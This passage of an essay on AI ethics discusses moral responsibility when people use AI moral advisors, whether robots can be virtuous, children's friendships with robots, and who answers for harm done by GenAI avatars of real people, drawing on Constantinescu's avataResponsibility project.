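They recommend using the app as a Socratic partner, an idea they take from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. The app would set out the medical facts and the likely consequences, show how different ethical theories apply, and question Adam's assumptions. Adam would then decide for himself.

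This could make him more responsible than if he had never used the app. Suppose he believes that his father has almost no chance of recovery, and the app helps him discover that the chance is about even. If he refuses treatment anyway because he wants to inherit the house, he can't plead ignorance, as he might have without the app. He would also deserve more praise if he used what he had learned to choose well. As in Constantinescu's work with Kaptein, his greater responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's.

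This depends on the app being right. If the app gives Adam a false figure that he has no reason to doubt, he has an excuse he wouldn't otherwise have had. The comparison with people who don't use such apps may also change over time. Once good advisors are cheap and common, refusing to consult one could be careless, and Aristotle doesn't excuse ignorance that results from carelessness.

People already ask chatbots for this kind of help. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia aged 18 to 23, for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. More than half used chatbots for personal advice. The respondents read examples of moral dilemmas, on subjects such as abortion and consent, imagined asking a chatbot like ChatGPT about them, and then rated the chatbot.

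Respondents who saw the chatbot as more autonomous and intentional tended to think it was better at telling right from wrong. With the other ratings held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived agency went with a rise of 0.28 in perceived morality. Respondents who found the chatbot intelligent or likeable also rated its morality higher, but they didn't see it as more of an agent.

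These perceptions are not evidence that a chatbot has any agency. One that seems highly autonomous could still fail all four of Constantinescu's conditions. The effects were also small, nobody talked to a chatbot during the study, and a single survey cannot show that one perception causes another. Still, the results for intelligence and likeability are a problem for Constantinescu and her colleagues' explanation of overreliance, which is that people mistakenly believe the advisor is a moral agent. If people can trust a chatbot's moral judgement without believing that, correcting the belief may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Liew and colleagues recommend disclaimers, but they also want chatbots to challenge users' assumptions and present other views, which is close to the Socratic use.

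### Can a robot be virtuous?

In their 2022 paper on social robots, Constantinescu and Crisp distinguish doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, which means doing it for the right reasons and from a settled disposition. Suppose a child in the path of a car could be pushed to safety by a passer-by, a rolling stone or a robot. If the robot's general task is to protect children and it has to work out how, Constantinescu and Crisp accept that it acts more like the passer-by than the stone, but they deny that it acts virtuously.

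Constantinescu and Crisp set aside the point that virtue also requires the right feelings, which AI lacks, because defenders of virtuous machines would call it too human-centred. They argue instead from character, reasons and circumstances. Aristotle says that a virtuous person acts with knowledge, chooses the action for its own sake, and does so from "a firm and unshakeable character". Constantinescu and Crisp allow that AI might soon meet the first two conditions, but not the third. This concedes more to AI than "Blame It on the AI?", which says that AI advisors cannot know the relevant details of a situation. The two papers are consistent only if knowing what you are doing is much easier than knowing the context in which you do it.

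A virtuous person is also glad to do the right thing, whereas someone with mere self-control does it reluctantly. Constantinescu and Crisp say that an AI system is neither glad nor reluctant, because it calculates an answer from its data. Their example of advanced AI is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games. An LLM seems far more like a virtuous person than AlphaZero does, since it can talk fluently about its motives, but their distinction between behaving virtuously and being virtuous applies to it just as well. A drawback of this distinction is that no amount of good behaviour could show that a machine was virtuous. Calculation also may not rule out acting for reasons, since a neuroscientist might describe a human brain in similar terms.

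The claim about character depends more on the technology. Developers now train LLMs to behave consistently, and researchers can test whether a model keeps to its values when users challenge them. If a model did so reliably for years, Constantinescu and Crisp would probably have to rely on the argument from feelings instead.

### Children and robots

The same Aristotelian view leads to a more favourable conclusion about children's friendships with robots. Aristotle distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character. A robot has no character, so it cannot be a friend in the last and fullest sense, and an adult who thinks it can is mistaken. But Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* that children treat friendship partly as play through which they learn, so a robot can help them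 practise affection, imagination and moral reasoning, much as an imaginary companion does.

Sparrow has argued that kicking a robot dog shows cruelty, but being kind to one doesn't show kindness, because nobody benefits. The lack of benefit matters less for a child, who is still acquiring virtues and needs the practice. But because children can also practise cruelty on robots, adults should take that cruelty seriously.

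Constantinescu and colleagues set the conditions that the robot should not return affection as if it were a true friend and that it should give children new problems to think about. When things go wrong, they argue, the blame should go to adults such as parents, developers and marketers. They also admit that the evidence is limited. Most children in the studies were meeting a complex robot for the first time, which may explain their enthusiasm, and researchers have hardly begun to follow children over several years.

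## Who answers for an AI avatar of a real person?

Unlike Adam's advisor app, which spoke only to Adam, an avatar speaks for its user, often with the user's face and voice, and other people may take its words as the user's own. Constantinescu is using her ERC grant of 1,494,688 euros to study who is morally responsible for what avatars do, in a project called avataResponsibility.

### The avataResponsibility project

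The project is about communities where people and organisations constantly use avatars, perhaps several at a time. *Moral responsibility in emergent avatar communities*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists as examples the Metaverse (a shared virtual world), an augmented Metaverse that overlaps with physical surroundings, and societies where people act through robots.

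Constantinescu and her team promise a "dynamic normative framework" for assigning responsibility in these communities. They want to establish what kind of agency avatars have, and when using an avatar expands or restricts a person's agency. They will also ask whether interactions between avatars, people and organisations can make everyone involved more responsible, as Constantinescu and Kaptein argued is possible between companies and their staff. The remaining objectives concern the ethical character of the community and how its members should praise and blame each other.

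CCEA is hosting five yearly workshops for the project. Dafarra, the roboticist who later co-wrote a chapter on avatars with Constantinescu, spoke at the first in October 2024, according to PhilEvents' *Where no proxy has gone before*. The second, in May 2025, was about avatars that run on LLMs. The third, scheduled for 8 and 9 October 2026, is about virtue. In PhilEvents' *AvataResponsibility 2026*, the organisers asked whether honesty, practical wisdom or care can belong to artificial or collective agents, or only to individual people. Crisp, who together with Constantinescu had argued that robots cannot be virtuous, was on the list of speakers.

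CORDIS's *Avatar agency* lists eight publications from the project, all from 2024 and 2025. Constantinescu wrote two of them alone and one with Kaptein. Her colleagues wrote about paternalistic AI in the care of older people, among other subjects. She sets out her own position on avatars most fully in her October 2025 article on whether GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps.

### What a GenAI avatar is

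Constantinescu defines a GenAI avatar by three features. It represents a real person, either on a screen or as a robot. It is personalised, because its developers trained an LLM on data about that person. And it is semi-autonomous, meaning the person controls it some of the time and it runs unsupervised the rest of the time.

One of her examples is an experimental customer service avatar from Japan that handles routine explanations by itself, so one human operator can look after three or more customers at once. Another comes from a competition for robotic avatars, where a team proposed that the operator steer the robot towards a screw and the robot then line up its own hand. In July 2025 Constantinescu tried a similar mixture of control in Genoa with the robot ergoCub, which can work either under remote control or largely by itself with LLMs, the Research Centre in Applied Ethics (2025) reported.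 None of these avatars is obviously personalised, so they illustrate semi-autonomy better than they illustrate the full definition.

Constantinescu also mentions avatars that translate their user's online lecture live. Suppose that Ana, a Romanian pharmacologist, uses one to teach nurses in Britain. She speaks Romanian, and an avatar with her face and voice gives the lecture in English. She says that a certain dose should be reduced "eventual", Romanian for "if need be", but the avatar says "eventually". A nurse unnecessarily reduces a patient's dose as a result, and the patient falls ill.

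### Sweeney on proxies

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, argues that an advanced avatar is a proxy for its user. She uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of a proxy as something that both represents a thing and can take its place. The word "cup" represents a cup but you can't drink from it, while oat milk can take the place of cow's milk without representing it. If Bill sends John to vote on his behalf at a council meeting, John does both, and the vote counts as Bill's. Bill is responsible for that vote, but not for a fight John starts at the meeting.

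A proxy doesn't always know what the person they represent would want. Bill may have told John which candidate to support, but not what to do if that candidate turns out to be a fraud. Sweeney calls this an epistemic gap. John can use common sense or ask Bill's friends. An avatar would have to predict Bill's wishes from data, and Sweeney doubts that it could weigh the evidence as sensitively as John could. Telling it to do nothing when it is unsure wouldn't help much, because it would often be unsure and doing nothing can also cause harm.

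Constantinescu presents the epistemic gap as another type of responsibility gap. But Sweeney says the familiar gap doesn't arise here, because we already know that the person the avatar represents is responsible. She thinks this is what makes avatars risky for their users, since Ana has to answer for advice she never gave.

Sweeney supports this partly with a legal rule that makes employers answerable for what their employees do. But someone can be legally liable without deserving blame, so the rule doesn't show that Ana deserves any. Sweeney is more convincing about whom people will hold responsible than about whether they will be right to do so.

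### The proxy-control paradox

Constantinescu thinks users lose control as well as knowledge. She starts from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that people often have to give up control to gain it. Her own version, the "proxy-control paradox", separates control over an outcome from control over the process that leads to it. With the avatar's help, Ana can make the nurses understand her better than she could alone, but only if she lets it choose the words. Constantinescu also imagines a robotic avatar that dodges a bullet before its user has time to react.

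This affects both of the usual conditions for moral responsibility. Ana doesn't fully meet the control condition, because she can't choose the English words as the avatar says them. She doesn't fully meet the epistemic condition either, because the avatar takes in its surroundings and responds before she can think about them. Constantinescu says the user becomes a "passive witness". Together, these shortfalls create a proxy gap, in which an avatar has caused harm but we cannot hold anyone morally responsible.

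It isn't clear why losing control over the process should matter so much. A driver with an automatic gearbox doesn't control the gear changes, but she is no less responsible for where the car goes. If an avatar gives its user more control over the outcome, the user should meet the control condition more easily. Constantinescu seems to accept this later in the article, where she uses the same paradox as a reason for holding users responsible. A control gap then exists only when the avatar fails to deliver the outcome its user wanted. Those are still the important cases, because people look for someone to blame when something goes wrong.

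### Blame without an investigation

Constantinescu compares avatar users to pilots who switch to autopilot in poor visibility. If the plane crashes, investigators find out what happened before anyone blames the pilot. She thinks the pilot is not to blame if the autopilot malfunctioned, or even if it worked properly and still caused the crash. But the pilot may be to blame for mishandling a warning, or for relying on the autopilot in conditions where they knew it made mistakes.

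An avatar looks and sounds like its user, so other people are likely to assume that she meant what it said and may not investigate whether she did. As evidence, Constantinescu cites an experiment in which people felt guilty about insults they had not uttered.

In *Examining sense of responsibility in an experience of robot avatar embodiment* (2018), Aymerich-Franch, Kishore and Slater had participants experience a humanoid robot's body as their own. Through the robot, participants talked to someone secretly working with the researchers. The robot used the participant's voice but also added words of its own, which were offensive for some participants and neutral for others. The researchers also varied whether participants controlled the robot's movements, which made four groups.

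Participants whose robot was offensive felt more guilt and shame, and apologised more. The illusion of owning the robot's body seems to have mattered less. It didn't significantly increase guilt or apologies in the 2018 conference paper, although the later journal article found a moderate association with apologising. In *Non immersive robot teleoperation does not reliably affect egocentric dishonesty*, people who operated a robot had a strong sense of controlling it but only a slight sense of being inside it.

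The insult experiment shows how users judge themselves, whereas Constantinescu is worried about how other people will judge them. Users may also apologise for an insult made in their voice out of politeness, whoever is at fault. People apologise even when the robot doesn't represent them. In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants told a supposed robot where to put items of laundry, and it deliberately made mistakes. Some of them apologised and wondered whether their instructions had been wrong. So the guilt may come from taking part in something that went badly, whether or not an avatar is involved. Still, people who blame themselves this easily may not protest when others blame them too.

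### Four conditions for blaming the user

Constantinescu thinks that the user can sometimes be responsible for what the avatar does, provided that:

- the user understands and accepts that generative AI will sometimes take over what the avatar says and does (understanding);
- the AI has learned from the user's own data, values and goals, and any extra training data comes from good examples in similar situations (personalisation);
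- the user can step in and stop the avatar along the way (veto);
- the avatar does in fact give the user more control over the outcome (outcome control).

Understanding and personalisation are meant to satisfy the epistemic condition, and veto and outcome control are meant to satisfy the control condition. Constantinescu calls these four a minimal set and allows for additions.

Ana knew that an AI system would choose her English words, and she agreed to it. It is less clear whether she understood enough, because nobody had told her that the system confused similar words in the two languages. Constantinescu admits that informed consent in medicine has the same problem. Personalisation is easier to judge. The developers trained the avatar on Ana's lectures and on good lectures by other pharmacologists, and Ana picked it from several products. If her university had made her use a generic one,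 Constantinescu wouldn't hold her responsible.

Ana also has a stop button and a live English transcript, but she is using the avatar because her English is poor, so she can't see that "eventually" is wrong and wouldn't know to stop it. The people who most need an avatar's help will often be the least able to catch its mistakes. Constantinescu asks for constant feedback between the avatar and its user. For Ana, this would have to be something she can judge, such as a translation back into Romanian.

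Constantinescu gives mistranslation as an example of an error the user is not responsible for, because the user lacks outcome control. So Ana is excused, even if she meets the other conditions. If the organisation behind the avatar hid its risks or sold it as fully reliable, we can blame the organisation. Otherwise, Constantinescu says, there may be a genuine "responsibility void".

### Does the outcome condition excuse too much?

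Almost any accident with an avatar could count as a failure of outcome control. People want to blame Ana because the lecture went wrong, but the outcome condition excuses her if the avatar's error was the cause. Users would then be responsible mainly for their successes and for harm they meant to cause.

Constantinescu discusses a harder case, in which the avatar works as designed but the result is still bad. At the 1987 White House summit, Reagan said that he and Gorbachev were meeting as "adversaries". The literal Russian equivalent sounded much harsher, so the American interpreter used the word for "competitors", and Gorbachev took it well. An avatar might have chosen the literal word and caused offence without malfunctioning. Constantinescu doesn't say whether its user would be to blame.

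A looser reading of the condition would only require an avatar to give its user more control in general. Ana's avatar would meet it by usually conveying her meaning far better than she could. But she could then be to blame for a mistake she had no way of noticing, which seems harsh.

Constantinescu's remarks about pilots suggest a better answer. Ana is not responsible for the word "eventually", but she may be responsible for deciding to give advice about doses through the avatar. That depends on whether she knew, or should have known, that it made mistakes of this kind. If the error was a complete surprise, she is innocent. Otherwise, she is in much the same position as Aristotle's drunk offender. She could have sent the nurses written instructions that an English-speaking colleague had checked, so she can't excuse herself just by pointing out that the avatar made the error.

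### The organisation behind the avatar

A proxy gap is supposed to be a case where no one is responsible, but Constantinescu's argument is mostly about the user. Even if Ana is not responsible, someone else could be.

Her use of "meaningful human control" has the same weakness. She takes the idea from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, for whom a system is under such control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and we can trace what it does to at least one person who designed or operated it. Constantinescu objects that an avatar's actions won't always match its user's input. This shows only that we can't always trace them to the user, and we might still trace them to a designer.

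Constantinescu says that organisations may be responsible, but she leaves a full account of this for other work. Her M3 article with Kaptein, published the following month, supplies part of that account by giving LLM developers a broader share of responsibility. In Ana's case, the company that sold the avatar could have tested it on medical lectures, and her university could have asked for the results. If either was careless, someone is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. A gap may remain if everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen the error, but it is the one Matthias described in 2004 and would exist even if the translation software didn't use an avatar.

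Avatars do seem to change who gets the blame. A nurse misled by ordinary translation software would probably complain about the software, but if Ana's avatar misled her, she would be more likely to complain about Ana. Sweeney points out that employers could take advantage of this by giving AI systems the identities of their staff, so that there is always a person to blame when something goes wrong.

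Pavis and Lees (2025) report in *AI human avatars* that British businesses are rapidly adopting software that creates avatars of workers, consumers and public figures, but lack guidance on buying it and complying with the law. Constantinescu's conditions could be most useful to employees. An employee who didn't choose her avatar, can't stop it and never learned how it works has a good case that others are to blame for what it does.

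### How much autonomy should avatars have?

Constantinescu recommends semi-autonomous avatars over fully autonomous ones. If responsibility is already unclear when a person is partly in control, she expects it to be even less clear when nobody is. She suggests that regulation encourage less autonomy, and that organisations state how they would take responsibility for avatars of their members.

The veto condition supports this, because a user can't stop an avatar that runs entirely without her. But partial supervision can make things worse for the supervisor. The customer service operator watching three conversations can't follow all of them closely, yet customers now have a person to complain about. Giving an avatar less autonomy protects users only if they have the time and information to use the control they keep.

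Constantinescu compares her understanding condition to a consent condition that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024. They argue that it is permissible to create and use a "digital duplicate" of a real person if the person gives informed and continuing consent, the duplicate does at least some good, people who deal with it know what it is, someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks, and the situation doesn't call for the real person. They allow that some duplicates might be permissible without meeting all these conditions.

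Whether a duplicate is permissible is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Ana's avatar might meet all five conditions and still leave us unsure whom to blame for the patient's illness. Conversely, a man who secretly copies his colleague's voice to defraud a bank violates several of the conditions, and he is clearly responsible.

Even so, two of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions affect who is to blame. If the nurses know they are listening to a machine translation, they can check anything surprising, so a user who conceals this deserves more of the blame. Danaher and Nyholm also think that whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects should normally be the one to reduce the risks, though sometimes it should be whoever benefits most or can best afford it, such as an employer. This second condition would help with the account of organisations that Constantinescu leaves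 for later.

Their condition about the real person's presence covers a wrong that Constantinescu's four conditions don't address. Sweeney imagines a doctor who finds it distressing to give patients bad news and would rather send an avatar. Even if the doctor understood the avatar perfectly, approved every word and could stop it at any moment, the patient could still blame her for not coming herself.
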